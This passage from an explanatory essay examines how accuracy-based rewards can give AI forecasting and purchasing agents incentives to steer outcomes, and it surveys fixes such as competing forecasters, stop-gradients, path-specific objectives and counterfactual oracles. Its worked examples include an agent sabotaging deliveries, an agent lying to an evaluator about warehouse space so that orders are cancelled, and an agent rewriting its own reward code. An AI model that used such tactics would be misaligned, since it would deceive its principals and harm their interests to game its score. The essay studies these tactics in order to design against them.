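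The biggest drawback is that someone has to specify what the evaluator values. Hudson notes that this is often difficult, and that asking the evaluator afterwards gives the agent a reason to bribe or threaten them. If the specification omits something the evaluator values, the agent may neglect it, as when a supplier paid only for punctuality delivers damaged goods on time.

### Scoring two forecasters against each other

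Hudson's approach keeps a symmetric scoring rule and lets the evaluator always take the best-looking option, but uses at least two agents. Each agent's score is

score of its own forecast − average score of the other agents' forecasts,

where the evaluator scores only the forecasts for the option they took, using any symmetric, strictly proper rule.

If an agent steers the evaluator towards a more predictable option, its rivals' forecasts become easier too, so steering gives it no advantage over them. Each agent can then outscore the others only by forecasting more accurately for whichever option the evaluator takes.

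The evaluator also needs a way to combine forecasts that disagree. In Hudson's main result, the evaluator uses the most favourable forecast for each option. The table shows what happens to the buyer when two agents, A and B, are both honest about rail.

| A's forecast for road | B's forecast for road | Buyer's choice | A's expected score | B's expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Road | 0 | 0 |
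| 0.2 | 0.5 | Road | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Rail | 0 | 0 |

If both agents lie, as in the bottom row, the buyer chooses rail. But B can now gain 0.22 by switching to an honest forecast, so this joint lie isn't stable.

Hudson's proof generalizes this reasoning. The agents' scores always add up to zero, and any agent can guarantee itself at least zero by being honest, so in equilibrium (when no agent can gain by changing its forecast alone) every agent expects zero. If the agents make a bad option look better than the best one really is, at least one of them could forecast the bad option honestly without changing the evaluator's choice, and would outscore whoever exaggerated. If an agent understates the best option, another can describe it honestly, get the evaluator to choose it, and outscore the first agent. Since someone could gain in either case, neither is an equilibrium.

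With two agents, the evaluator can instead average the forecasts, as long as the evaluator's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. Hudson also proves that the only symmetric rules that reward honesty whatever the evaluator prefers are those of this zero-sum form. Developers therefore shouldn't expect such incentives to arise by accident.

The agents have no reason to lie about the options the evaluator doesn't take, but they have only a limited reason to be honest about them. An evaluator who wants honest forecasts for those options too can choose at random among the ones they find acceptable. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires the evaluator to take a terrible option.

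The evaluator also has to describe the options in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about the dishes, so the forecasts can still influence what the diner orders. More detail means more options, but the evaluator can narrow these down by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining options with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

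Hudson tested the idea in the toy experiment from the previous section, in which small neural networks used eight variables to forecast which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions. A network rewarded only for its own accuracy had learned to influence the decision. When Hudson scored each forecast against another from the same network, the forecasts kept getting more accurate across all eight actions, and the decision maker's results kept improving. This worked about equally well whether the two forecasts were identical or differed slightly because parts of the network had been randomly switched off.

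The theory assumes that the agents know the same things. In *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a longer account of the work, Hudson describes a rival that knows nothing and considers every outcome equally likely. The rival's score is the same whatever the evaluator chooses, so subtracting it doesn't remove the other agent's incentive to manipulate. More generally, an agent can gain by steering the evaluator towards questions that the agent knows more about than its rivals do.

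The accuracy test has the same weakness because its calculation has the same form as Hudson's, with the evaluator's earlier belief as a less informed rival to the agent. Replacing that belief with an equally informed rival would remove the reward for bringing about outcomes the evaluator didn't expect. But the score would then no longer measure what the evaluator had learned, because two honest agents would each expect a score of zero however much they taught the evaluator.

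Hudson suggests using copies of the same model so that the agents know the same things. But a copy might reason that the other copy will say whatever it says. It would then expect to score zero for any forecast and would have no reason to be accurate. Hudson regards preventing this reasoning as an open problem, and now doubts that any rule can guarantee honesty at the outset when agents have private information.

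### When the agent can act after forecasting

An agent that can send emails or cancel orders can affect the outcome after giving its forecast. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, point out that a prediction market on terrorist attacks may encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product launch may encourage sabotage. They call a scoring arrangement principal-aligned if it gives agents no reason to take actions that harm the principal (whoever asks for the forecasts), and they work out which proper scoring rules have this property.

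For Brier loss, a short calculation shows what such a rule needs. Suppose the agent has announced a chance p that the goods will arrive on time. Its loss is (1 − p)² if they do and p² if they don't, so a late delivery saves it

(1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p.

Causing a delay never saves the agent more than one point. If the buyer gives a one-point bonus for punctual delivery, the agent can't gain by causing a delay, whatever it has forecast. With a smaller bonus, an agent that had made a very pessimistic forecast could still gain from sabotage.

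The bonus reverses the result of the original supplier example. An agent that honestly reports a 0.7 chance of on-time delivery expects a reward of 0.49. The saboteur, which lowers the chance to 0.05, expects 0.0025, and the expediter, which raises it to 0.95, expects about 0.90. The agent still has a reason to affect the delivery, but only in the direction the buyer wants.

This protection becomes expensive with many forecasters. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, a principal-aligned arrangement can cost the principal up to about n times as much as one without the safeguard. They find a similar cost when the principal's preferences are uncertain or the forecasters can take only certain actions.

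The extra cost seems to come from having to pay each trader a separate bonus. In a market scored with Brier loss, each trader is paid the reduction in loss from the previous estimate to their own, so the payments add up to the reduction from the first estimate to the last, however many traders take part. A trader who lowers the estimated chance of punctual delivery from 0.7 to 0.2 gains 0.45 if the goods are late and loses 0.55 if they are on time. That trader needs a one-point bonus for punctual delivery to stop preferring a delay. Any other trader in the same position could also cause the delay and needs a bonus too, so the total bonus grows with the number of such traders.

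The cost of large bonuses for the outcome may matter less in AI training, where rewards are numbers and not money. But these bonuses could make accuracy a small part of the total reward, and an agent might then take longer to learn to forecast.

Competition between forecasters doesn't require anyone to say which outcomes are harmful, but it doesn't stop an agent from acting in secret. In the comments on *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a reader imagines a presidential election that everyone expects Bob to win, in which one forecaster bribes Bob to drop out and bets on Alice. Hudson agrees that forecasters who can influence the world in ways other than making predictions can make their own predictions more accurate, but replies that a predictive model can, by default, only make predictions. That default doesn't apply to a purchasing agent with an email account, which can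 also send messages.

Applying Hudson's formula to the supplier example suggests that competition could strengthen the incentive to steer. Suppose two agents both know that the order has a 0.3 chance of being late. One secretly raises the chance to 0.95 and forecasts 0.95, while the other forecasts 0.3. Their expected Brier losses are 0.0475 and 0.47, giving the saboteur an advantage of about 0.42, compared with a gain of about 0.20 under the original accuracy test. If it had lowered the chance to 0.05, its advantage would have been only about 0.06, because its rival already expected the order to be on time.

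The saboteur gains only because its rival doesn't know the plan. If both agents knew it, both would forecast 0.95 and score zero. An evaluator could therefore require each agent to declare its planned actions, and could then show each declaration to the rival before either agent forecasts. This would remove the gain from declared actions, but an agent could still gain from actions it concealed.

Penalizing interference may also help. Di, Dimitrov and He studied a prediction market in which two traders can both influence the event being predicted. They found that when the costs of the traders' possible actions differ by an amount within a certain range, the market gives traders the right incentives whatever its starting estimate. Their model covers only two traders and at most four rounds of trading, so it offers limited guidance on what penalties would deter an AI agent.

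### Rewarding accuracy but not predictability

Boeken and colleagues propose estimating the uncertainty term in the expected Brier loss, q(1 − q), and removing it from the score. The score then depends only on the squared error, so making an event more predictable no longer improves it.

The evaluator needs at least two outcomes under the same conditions to make this estimate. If a share m of n similar orders arrive late after a forecast of p, the estimated squared error is

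(p − m)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

For example, if the agent forecasts 0.8 and 12 of 20 orders are late, the estimate is 0.04 − 0.0126 = 0.0274. Individual estimates vary, but their average equals the true squared error.

In the example where announcing p makes the chance of lateness 0.3 + 0.5p, the best forecast under this score is the honest one, 0.6, whereas under ordinary Brier loss it was 1. In the bank-run example, all three correct forecasts get the same score, and a false forecast that a run is certain no longer scores best.

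The accuracy test also gives credit for the error in the evaluator's earlier belief, so it would need a further change. The evaluator would have to score only the error that remains after the agent has spoken.

Even then, an agent that didn't know the true chance could gain by controlling the outcome. Suppose it thinks a supplier's chance of being late is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Its best forecast is 0.3, with an expected squared error of 0.04. If it can set the chance itself, it can forecast any number and set the chance to match, which reduces the error to zero.

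Developers can also remove the reward for predictability by changing how they train the forecaster. Training usually changes a model in small steps, each in the direction that lowers its loss. In the example where the chance of lateness is 0.3 + 0.5p, that direction depends on whether the calculation includes the forecast's effect on the outcome.

| Current forecast | Chance that follows | Next step if training counts the forecast's effect | Next step if training holds the outcome fixed |
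| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | Up | Up |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Up | No change |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | Up | Down |

If training counts the forecast's effect on the outcome, the expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1p, so the forecast p keeps rising until it reaches 1. If training holds the outcome fixed, each step moves the forecast towards the chance of the event that the forecast has just produced. The next forecast may change that chance, but the process settles at 0.6, where the forecast equals the chance it produces.

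Treutlein and Hudson analyse this kind of training in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. A stop-gradient is an instruction that makes training software treat a quantity as a constant, even if the model's output influences it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several other procedures, including a prediction market in which no trader has much weight, also lead to fixed points or close to them.

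Hudson's second experiment compared this method, which holds the decision fixed during each update, with competition between forecasters, starting from networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision maker. Holding the decision fixed reduced the manipulation, and competition between identical forecasts worked about as well because it led to nearly the same updates. Competition between two slightly different forecasts reduced manipulation faster and further, and gave the decision maker better results. Hudson speculates that when the forecasts differ, the more accurate forecaster benefits if the decision maker chooses the action they disagree about, which helps training correct errors about actions that would otherwise go untested.

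Neither method makes the forecaster prefer a good fixed point to a bad one. When training holds the outcome fixed, a newspaper that starts with a forecast of 0.7 for bank runs still ends up at 0.9. Hudson also considers competition over a single forecast, in which one agent's forecast is public and the others stay hidden until the outcome is known. The agents then agree on a fixed point if one exists, but have no preference between fixed points. Hudson mentions the hope that bad outcomes won't be fixed points because people will try to prevent them, but doesn't consider this argument robust. In a bank run, depositors cause the bad outcome by trying to protect themselves from it.

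To hold the outcome fixed, developers must also train the forecast separately from the agent's other actions, because a single accuracy score for a whole episode would reinforce emails that steer the outcome. They could correct the forecast against the recorded outcome, as they do with historical data, and keep the accuracy score from affecting how the agent learns to write emails. The emails would then need another reward. If the agent were rewarded for punctual delivery, it would still try to influence the outcome, but to benefit the buyer rather than to make its forecast accurate.

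## Judging a belief and judging the act that made it true

Philosophers who study rational belief have run into the same difficulty. According to accuracy-first epistemology, accuracy is what fundamentally makes a belief good, and we should follow rules such as the laws of probability because they help us to be accurate. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, note that defenders of this view at first considered only cases in which the truth doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Proper scoring rules rest on the same assumption.

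In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves dropped the assumption and described cases in which a person's credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) changes the chance of the things the person has beliefs about. Having the belief is enough to change the chance, without anyone announcing a forecast or cancelling an order.

### Three beliefs that affect the world

In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence, and Alice can't hide how she feels. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. Only a credence of 0.5 matches the chance it produces, so it is the only fixed point, like a forecast that stays correct after it is announced. It also has the lowest expected Brier loss, 0.25. If Alice were sure she would be passed over, she would certainly get the job, and her loss would be 1.

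In Leap, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, and confidence helps him jump. His chance of clearing it equals his credence x that he will. Any credence he has therefore matches the chance, but some score better than others. His expected loss is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 if his credence is 0.5 and zero if he is certain that he will succeed or certain that he will fail.

The third case is Imps. Emily is walking through a garden and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − x/2 chance of coming out to play.

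If Emily believes there is a child in front of her, each of the other ten has an even chance of coming out. Her best option is to give each a credence of 0.5, which carries an inaccuracy penalty of 0.25 per child. If she denies that there is a child in front of her, she is completely wrong about that child, but the other ten are certain to come out and she can be certain that they will.

| Credence in the child in front of her | Chance that each other child comes out | Loss on the child in front | Expected loss on the other ten | Total |
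| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In general, if Emily matches her other credences to the chances, her expected total loss is

(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

This rises all the way from x = 0 to x = 1, so any doubt about the child in front of her improves her score. (The number of children matters. With only four in the summerhouse, the terms would cancel and Emily's loss would be 1 whatever she believed about the child in front of her.)

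Greaves calls Emily's opportunity an "epistemic bribe", and uses it to argue against accuracy-first epistemology. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If accuracy-first epistemology is right, a rational person has whatever credences will make their beliefs as accurate as possible.
2. Any reasonable measure of accuracy takes all of a person's beliefs into account, so gains on many questions can outweigh a loss on one.
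3. Emily's beliefs will be most accurate overall if she denies that there is a child in front of her.
4. So if accuracy-first epistemology is right, it is rational for Emily to deny it.
5. It is not rational to deny what you can plainly see.
6. So accuracy-first epistemology misdescribes rational belief.

In a passage that Konek and Levinstein quote, Greaves admits feeling torn about whether Emily should take the bribe. But a theory that required her to take it would be hard to accept as an account of responding well to evidence.

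### Whether the bribe pays

Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, reject the third step. They object that the calculation counts only eleven of Emily's beliefs, although those eleven commit her to many others. One concerns the claim that the child in front of her and the first summerhouse child are either both outside or both not. If Emily takes the bribe, her credence in this claim drops from 0.5 to 0, while its chance rises from 0.5 to 1. Other combined beliefs become more accurate, though. For example, her credence that the first two summerhouse children will both come out rises from 0.25 to 1, and they do.

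Eleven children can each be outside or not, which gives 2,048 possible combinations. Joyce and Weatherson score Emily's beliefs about each combination and about every statement that the actual combination belongs to a given set. Her average Brier loss is then about 0.25 if she respects the evidence and 0.5 if she takes the bribe, which is the worst that anyone with consistent beliefs can get on this measure.

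The choice of questions also matters in ordinary forecasting. In another of their examples, one forecaster gives a zero chance of rain for every day of the week. A second expects a single storm, with a 0.75 chance that it comes on Wednesday and a 0.25 chance that it comes on Thursday. The storm comes on Thursday. When each day is scored separately, the first forecaster's total loss is 1 and the second's is 1.125, although only the second predicted a storm.

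Joyce and Weatherson's result covers bribes that require someone to become certain of one specific false combination. They concede that accepting a smaller bribe can still lower a person's expected loss. Suppose someone rightly has a credence of 0.9 in one statement and 0.5 in another, and raising the first credence to 0.91 would make the second statement certain to be true. The change adds 0.0001 to their expected loss on the first statement and subtracts 0.25 on the second.

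An AI agent could make the same kind of trade on its evaluator's behalf. Suppose an evaluator judges a purchasing agent by adding up the Brier losses on eleven questions. One is whether the warehouse has room, which it does. The other ten are whether each of ten orders will arrive by Friday, and each order has an even chance of doing so. The evaluator starts with a credence of 0.5 on every question, and will cancel all ten orders if it comes to think the warehouse is probably full. The last column of the table uses Joyce and Weatherson's fuller count.

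| What the agent tells the evaluator | Evaluator's credence that there is room | Loss on the warehouse | Loss on the ten orders | Total | Average loss over all combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| The truth | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| A convincing lie | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A half-convincing lie | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

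If the evaluator believes the lie, they cancel the orders and then know for certain that nothing will arrive. The lie leaves them sure of something false, but it lowers their total loss by 1.75, seven times as much as telling the truth would. Unlike the saboteur, this agent passes the accuracy test by deceiving the evaluator about one thing and making ten others predictable.

The fuller count detects the convincing lie, but not the one that leaves the evaluator 60% sure that the warehouse is full. It also barely rewards the agent for honesty. Telling the truth about the warehouse lowers the average loss by only about 0.0001, because the evaluator still has 1,024 equally likely combinations to choose from. If the evaluator scores only the ten orders, either lie gets a perfect score.

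An evaluator could instead refuse to let gains on some questions make up for losses on others. The philosopher Selim Berker defends a similar principle for beliefs. In his view, a belief is no better for helping someone to have true beliefs about other things. Joyce and Weatherson think this goes too far. They describe a forecaster with a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it won't. Changing both to 0.5 always makes one of them less accurate, but it lowers the average loss from 0.26 to 0.25 whatever the weather does. That seems a good reason to allow some trades when people revise their own beliefs, but a weaker reason to let an agent make trades for them. Checking each question separately would expose both warehouse lies, but not the original saboteur, whose evaluator had no false belief about the delivery.

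### Fitting the world and changing it

Konek and Levinstein grant that taking the bribe increases overall accuracy. They object that "as accurate as possible", in the first step of Greaves's argument, is ambiguous. It can refer to how well a state of belief fits the world, or to how much accuracy a person produces by coming to be in that state, so the second reading evaluates an act.

An example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrates the difference. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man puts margarine in his basket, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to fix it by crossing out "butter" on the list. If the detective writes down butter when the basket contains margarine, the mistake is in the notes.

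Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The man's list expresses what he wants, and his actions are good if they make the world match it, whereas the detective's notes express beliefs and are good if they match the world. Konek and Levinstein conclude that we should judge acts by what they cause and states of belief by how well they fit the world.

You can use Brier loss to judge both a belief state and the act of adopting it. You average the state's loss using the actual chances when judging the state, and using the chances as they would be if you adopted it when judging the act.

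Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. She is certain that there is no child in front of her and that the other ten will come out. Given how things now stand, her beliefs have a loss of 1, and they would fit the world perfectly if she were also certain that there is a child in front of her. But if she adopted those better-fitting beliefs, each of the ten children would have only an even chance of coming out, and her expected loss would be 5. So taking the bribe was the best act for someone who wanted only accuracy, but it put her in a state that she has reason to think is worse than another.

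Konek and Levinstein count a person as irrational if, given their evidence, they ought to prefer some other state of belief to their own. By this standard, Emily is irrational if she takes the bribe. If she believes her eyes and gives the other ten a credence of 0.5 each, no other beliefs have a better expected fit with the chances, so she is rational despite her loss of 2.5. Alice is rational only if her credence is 0.5. If it were 0.2, her chance of promotion would be 0.8, so she ought to think a credence of 0.8 more accurate than her own. Bob is rational whatever his credence, because it always matches his chance.

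The verdict on Emily needs one more principle. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, then her credences imply that all her beliefs are perfectly accurate. Konek and Levinstein therefore add that someone who knows the real chances should use those, rather than their distorted credences, to estimate how accurate a state is. They acknowledge that this principle isn't fully general, since a bribe could also require false beliefs about the chances.

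One might object that this gives Emily no advice on becoming more accurate. They reply that such advice belongs to practical reasoning. Building a particle collider or reading your sister's diary might make your beliefs more accurate, but leaving the diary closed doesn't make your beliefs irrational. Persuading yourself that there is no child on the lawn is another such act. It can be a good way to get something you want without being a rational response to what you see.

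They also accept that there may be no rational belief. If Alice's boss is certain to promote her when her credence is below 0.5 and certain not to otherwise, she ought to want to change whatever credence she has. They attribute this to the way the world is rather than to a flaw in their theory.

### Doubts about separating states from acts

Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* discusses a case with the same structure as Leap. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you can. You previously thought that your credence should be 0.5 if the teacher ever told you this. Under a rule of maximizing accuracy, you should instead become certain, and certainty of success is no better than certainty of failure.

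Carr thinks this conflicts with the evidence. The teacher's statement favours neither result, so it seems reasonable to remain unsure. You might also have good evidence, perhaps from past experience, that you tend to stay unsure in such situations. It would also be strange for the same evidence to support complete confidence and complete disbelief but nothing in between.

Joyce suggested in a 2013 talk that we can approve of adopting some beliefs and still disapprove of the resulting state. Carr replies that this doesn't work for the handstand. If you become certain that you will succeed, you will succeed, and there is nothing wrong with the belief you end up with. The problem is the change of mind, because your credence rose from 0.5 to 1 without your learning anything that favoured success. But the rule of maximizing accuracy recommends that change. Konek and Levinstein avoid the conflict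 by accepting every credence in such a case, but they seem to have no way to criticize someone who jumps to certainty for no reason.

Carr also questions what it means to judge a state apart from the effects of being in it. In Emily's case, it means giving a set of beliefs a perfect score for matching a situation that would no longer exist if she held them. You can compare a list of numbers with the facts in such a situation, but it is hard to see why someone who wants their own beliefs to be accurate should care about the result. Carr still prefers this kind of scoring because it fits our judgements about evidence better. This means giving up the idea that rational belief is a pursuit of accuracy, and Carr admits that the scoring then needs another justification, which nobody has yet supplied.

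Michael Caie argued in 2013 that it can be rational to break the laws of probability because doing so can make your credences more accurate. In Carr's version of his argument, you will manage the handstand only if your credence that you will is 0.5 or lower. The most accurate option is a credence of 0.5 that you will succeed and 0 that you will fail. You then succeed, and your total loss is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a consistent pair of 0.5 and 0.5. Carr draws the opposite lesson from the same kind of example, that rationality doesn't require us to maximize accuracy.

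In his later paper *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie writes that he isn't sure bribes refute the view that we should judge beliefs by the accuracy they bring about. If a simple theory gives sensible answers in most cases, its surprising answers in the rest might be right too. He thinks this view has a more widespread problem. To compare beliefs by their consequences, a person needs some expectation of what each possible set of beliefs would lead to. People often can't even conceive of all the relevant possibilities, so they have no such expectation for infinitely many sets of beliefs. Caie argues that the theory must then permit every set of beliefs, forbid every set, or make no judgement at all. Yet we can usually tell reasonable beliefs from unreasonable ones in these cases.

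An accuracy test for AI agents partly avoids this problem, because the evaluator scores a short list of questions after the outcomes are known and doesn't have to foresee anything. But because the list is short, the agent can improve its score by making unscored beliefs less accurate, as in the warehouse example.

### What this means for the accuracy test

The accuracy test applies to an agent's influence on its evaluator, and influencing someone is an act. Konek and Levinstein don't discuss such a test, but they grant that taking the bribe is the best act for someone who wants only accuracy. An agent rewarded only for the accuracy of its evaluator's beliefs is in the same position. Konek and Levinstein's argument can show that the evaluator's beliefs are rational, but it seems to give no reason to mark down an agent that changed the world to fit them.

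The saboteur's evaluator ends up with a credence that matches the chance of a late delivery, so no other credence would fit better. Konek and Levinstein make a similar point about a case in which God believes that there is light and the belief causes the light. The belief is good once it is true, but not because it caused the light. If Anscombe's detective wrote "butter" and then slipped some butter into the man's basket, her notes would be correct. She would be at fault for tampering with the basket, which nobody could discover by reading the notes.

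The evaluator is also more innocent than Emily, who knows about the bribe and can see the child. An evaluator who has good reason to trust an agent, and doesn't know that it is holding up the order, responds properly to the evidence. Checking the evaluator's reasoning therefore doesn't protect against the agent.

The test requires beliefs and outcomes to match. The *Counterfactualism Handout* observes that norms of this form don't settle which side should change when the two differ. Anscombe's example suggests that a belief should change to fit the outcome, but nothing in the test's score requires this.

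A defender of the test could answer that a buyer has good reason to object to sabotage, because the buyer wants the goods as well as accuracy. But that doesn't explain why it is wrong to credit the expediter with informing the buyer when it got its high score by pressing the supplier.

Konek and Levinstein themselves offer a better answer in reply to the objection that their standard can't be a good means to accuracy, since it sometimes requires people to accept less accuracy. They compare two ways to choose a birthday present. In the first, you buy your partner socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. In the second, you pay attention to her and buy what you think she already wants. The pill will probably produce a closer match between the present and her desires. But the second method is the good one if we care about fitting the present to her desires rather than her desires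 to the present.

We can judge an agent's influence in the same way. The influence is still an act judged by accuracy, but the agent gets credit only for accuracy that comes from fitting the evaluator's beliefs to the world. The saboteur and the expediter would get no credit for changing the delivery date, but the buyer could still reward the expediter separately for its help. This changes the test, though, because comparing the evaluator's earlier and later beliefs with the final outcome can't show whether they match because the agent corrected the beliefs or because it changed the outcome. Someone also has to estimate how likely a late delivery would have been if the agent had left the order alone.

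That comparison is easier to make sense of when the agent acts on the outcome directly than when the evaluator's belief affects the outcome. Your partner already wants something before you go shopping, but Bob's chance of clearing the chasm depends on what he comes to believe. If he asks a coach how likely he is to make it, and believes whatever the coach says, the coach can't simply report a chance that already exists.

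## Counting only the accuracy gained by informing

The coach can still report the chance Bob would have had if the coach had kept quiet, because that chance doesn't depend on the report. If Bob would have stood at the edge with a credence of 0.6, that chance is 0.6 whatever the coach says.

The same idea gives the most direct repair of the accuracy test. The evaluator first specifies a default action for the agent, such as saying and doing nothing. The baseline outcome is what would have happened if the agent had taken the default action. The repaired test scores the evaluator's beliefs against the baseline outcome and ignores what actually happened. Write q₀ for the baseline chance and, as before, p₀ and p₁ for the evaluator's beliefs before and after the agent speaks. The agent then earns

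(p₀ − q₀)² − (p₁ − q₀)².

The agent cannot change q₀, so the score meets the condition that proper scoring rules depend on. The agent scores highest by bringing the evaluator's belief to q₀. In the original supplier example, q₀ is 0.3 and the highest score any agent can get is 0.04.

| Agent | Evaluator's new belief | Final chance of a missed deadline | Gain under the original test | Gain against the baseline |
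| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest agent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Bluffer | 0.95 | 0.3 | −0.3825 | −0.3825 |
| Saboteur | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.2025 | −0.3825 |
| Expediter | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2025 | −0.0225 |

The saboteur now scores the same as the bluffer, because both told the evaluator the same thing. The expediter loses a little, because 0.05 is slightly further from 0.3 than the evaluator's original belief of 0.5 was.

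### Dividing the saboteur's gain

The saboteur raised the evaluator's belief from 0.5 to 0.95 and the chance of lateness from 0.3 to 0.95. We can find how much each change contributed to its gain of 0.2025 by making the changes one at a time.

If the belief changes first, the expected Brier loss rises from 0.25 to 0.6325, so informing contributes −0.3825. Moving the chance to 0.95 then lowers the loss to 0.0475, so the changed outcome contributes +0.585. The two contributions add up to 0.2025.

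If the outcome changes first, the evaluator still assigns it a probability of 0.5 and has an expected loss of 0.25 whatever the true chance is, so the delay adds no accuracy. The evaluator's belief then moves to 0.95, the loss falls from 0.25 to 0.0475, and the report gets credit for the whole reduction of 0.2025.

Both calculations are correct, yet they disagree about whether the saboteur informed its evaluator very badly or very well. In general, their figures for informing differ by

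2 × change in belief × change in chance,

which here is 2 × 0.45 × 0.65 = 0.585. They agree only if the agent leaves the belief or the chance alone.

The original accuracy test is equivalent to changing the outcome first. It scores the old and new beliefs against the final outcome, so it counts the delay as a fact the evaluator needed to learn, even though the agent caused the delay.

Averaging the two calculations would still reward steering. The expediter would get −0.0225 for informing if the belief changed first and 0.2025 if the outcome did, for an average of 0.09, more than twice what the honest agent earns. A test that credits only informing therefore has to change the belief first, while the outcome stays at its baseline. The justification for this order is the evaluator's aim of rewarding the agent for describing the world as the agent found it, rather than anything in the arithmetic.

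### Following an effect along one path

Causal diagrams make the repair more precise. A causal diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to something it affects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm, and the alarm can prompt the security company to call. If you set off the alarm yourself, the company may call, but you don't cause a burglary, because intervening on a variable affects only the variables downstream of it.

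To include an agent, one marks some variables as its decisions and others as its utility, the quantity it tries to maximize. For the purchasing agent under the original accuracy test, the diagram has two main paths:

- agent's action → evaluator's belief → score
- agent's action → delivery → score

The upper path is the informing route and the lower path is the outcome route. An arrow may also run from the belief to the delivery, because a buyer who expects a delay may hold back the deposit.

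Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, prove that a diagram with one decision allows an incentive to control a variable if and only if a path runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. The agent must be able to affect the variable, and the variable must affect the agent's utility. An earlier definition ignored whether the agent could affect the variable, so it implied that a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once. The delivery lies on such a path, so an agent that maximizes the original score can have a reason to control it.

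Carey and colleagues also show how to isolate an action's effect along one path. In their example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online, which affects test results both directly and by changing attendance. To isolate the effect through attendance, they ask what the results would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance changed as if it were online. This combines two scenarios that can't both happen. A path-specific effect is the effect an action has through the chosen paths alone, with everything else behaving as it would under the default action.

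In the repaired accuracy test, the belief responds to what the agent really did, and the delivery stays as it would have been under the default. Write a for the agent's action, ā for the default, p(a) for the evaluator's belief after the action, and Y(ā) for the baseline outcome, which is 1 if the order would have been late and 0 if not. The score for one order is

(p₀ − Y(ā))² − (p(a) − Y(ā))².

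For a given baseline chance q₀, this averages out to the earlier formula. Using Y(ā) prevents the agent from affecting the score through the delivery, even by making a forecast that leads the buyer to hold back the deposit.

### Objectives that ignore a path

Taylor's 2016 post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* formalized an early version of this idea, which it credits to Chris Olah. In its example, an AI system maximizes its reward but ignores any effect its actions have on the reward by changing the source code of the program that computes it, so the system has no incentive to rewrite that code.

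*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the approach to agents that take many actions in sequence. It deals with "delicate state", a part of the world for which it is hard to write a good reward and which deliberate action can easily harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. A developer may not trust anyone to specify which beliefs a recommendation system should encourage, but can still remove the system's incentive to change them.

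Developers can have other reasons for keeping something out of a reward. Farquhar and colleagues mention market prices, which the law may forbid a firm to influence deliberately, and systems with separate roles, such as courts in which judges apply the law without regard to political consequences. The purchasing agent's case seems closest to that of the judges. A buyer knows that punctual delivery is better than late, but wants the accuracy score to measure only how well the agent informs.

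They reward the agent as if the delicate part of the world had developed as it would under a default action, while everything else responds to what the agent actually does. They test this on an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent gets a reward of 1 for taking the long way round and 10 for taking the short way, but a person is blocking the short way. The agent can push the person into a river, which brings no reward in itself but clears the short way.

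An ordinary agent pushes the person aside and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent calculates its rewards as if the person will stay on the path, so it expects no reward from the short way and takes the long way for a reward of 1. It still responds to where the person actually is. When the researchers gave it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident, and it then took the short way. A purchasing agent with this kind of objective would take account of a port strike but would have no reason to cause a delay.

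Carroll and colleagues describe designs like this as hiding an incentive, because the system chooses its actions using a deliberately inaccurate causal model. The purchasing agent's emails can delay an order, but its score leaves that effect out. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) supports the view that leaving it out changes what the agent is trying to do. Using a formal definition of intention, it proves that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. The repaired score has no such path through the delivery, so if an agent that maximized only this score delayed an order, the delay would be a side effect.

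The theorem covers agents that maximize the stated utility. A trained agent may have acquired other goals, and Carroll and colleagues stress that one must consider the whole training setup, not just the objective, to work out its incentives.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The repaired test requires knowing what would have happened under the default action. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a way to observe this directly for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. On a few randomly chosen occasions, the answer goes to an automatic scorer and nobody reads it. The scorer waits for the outcome, then rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. On all other occasions, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people read its answer.

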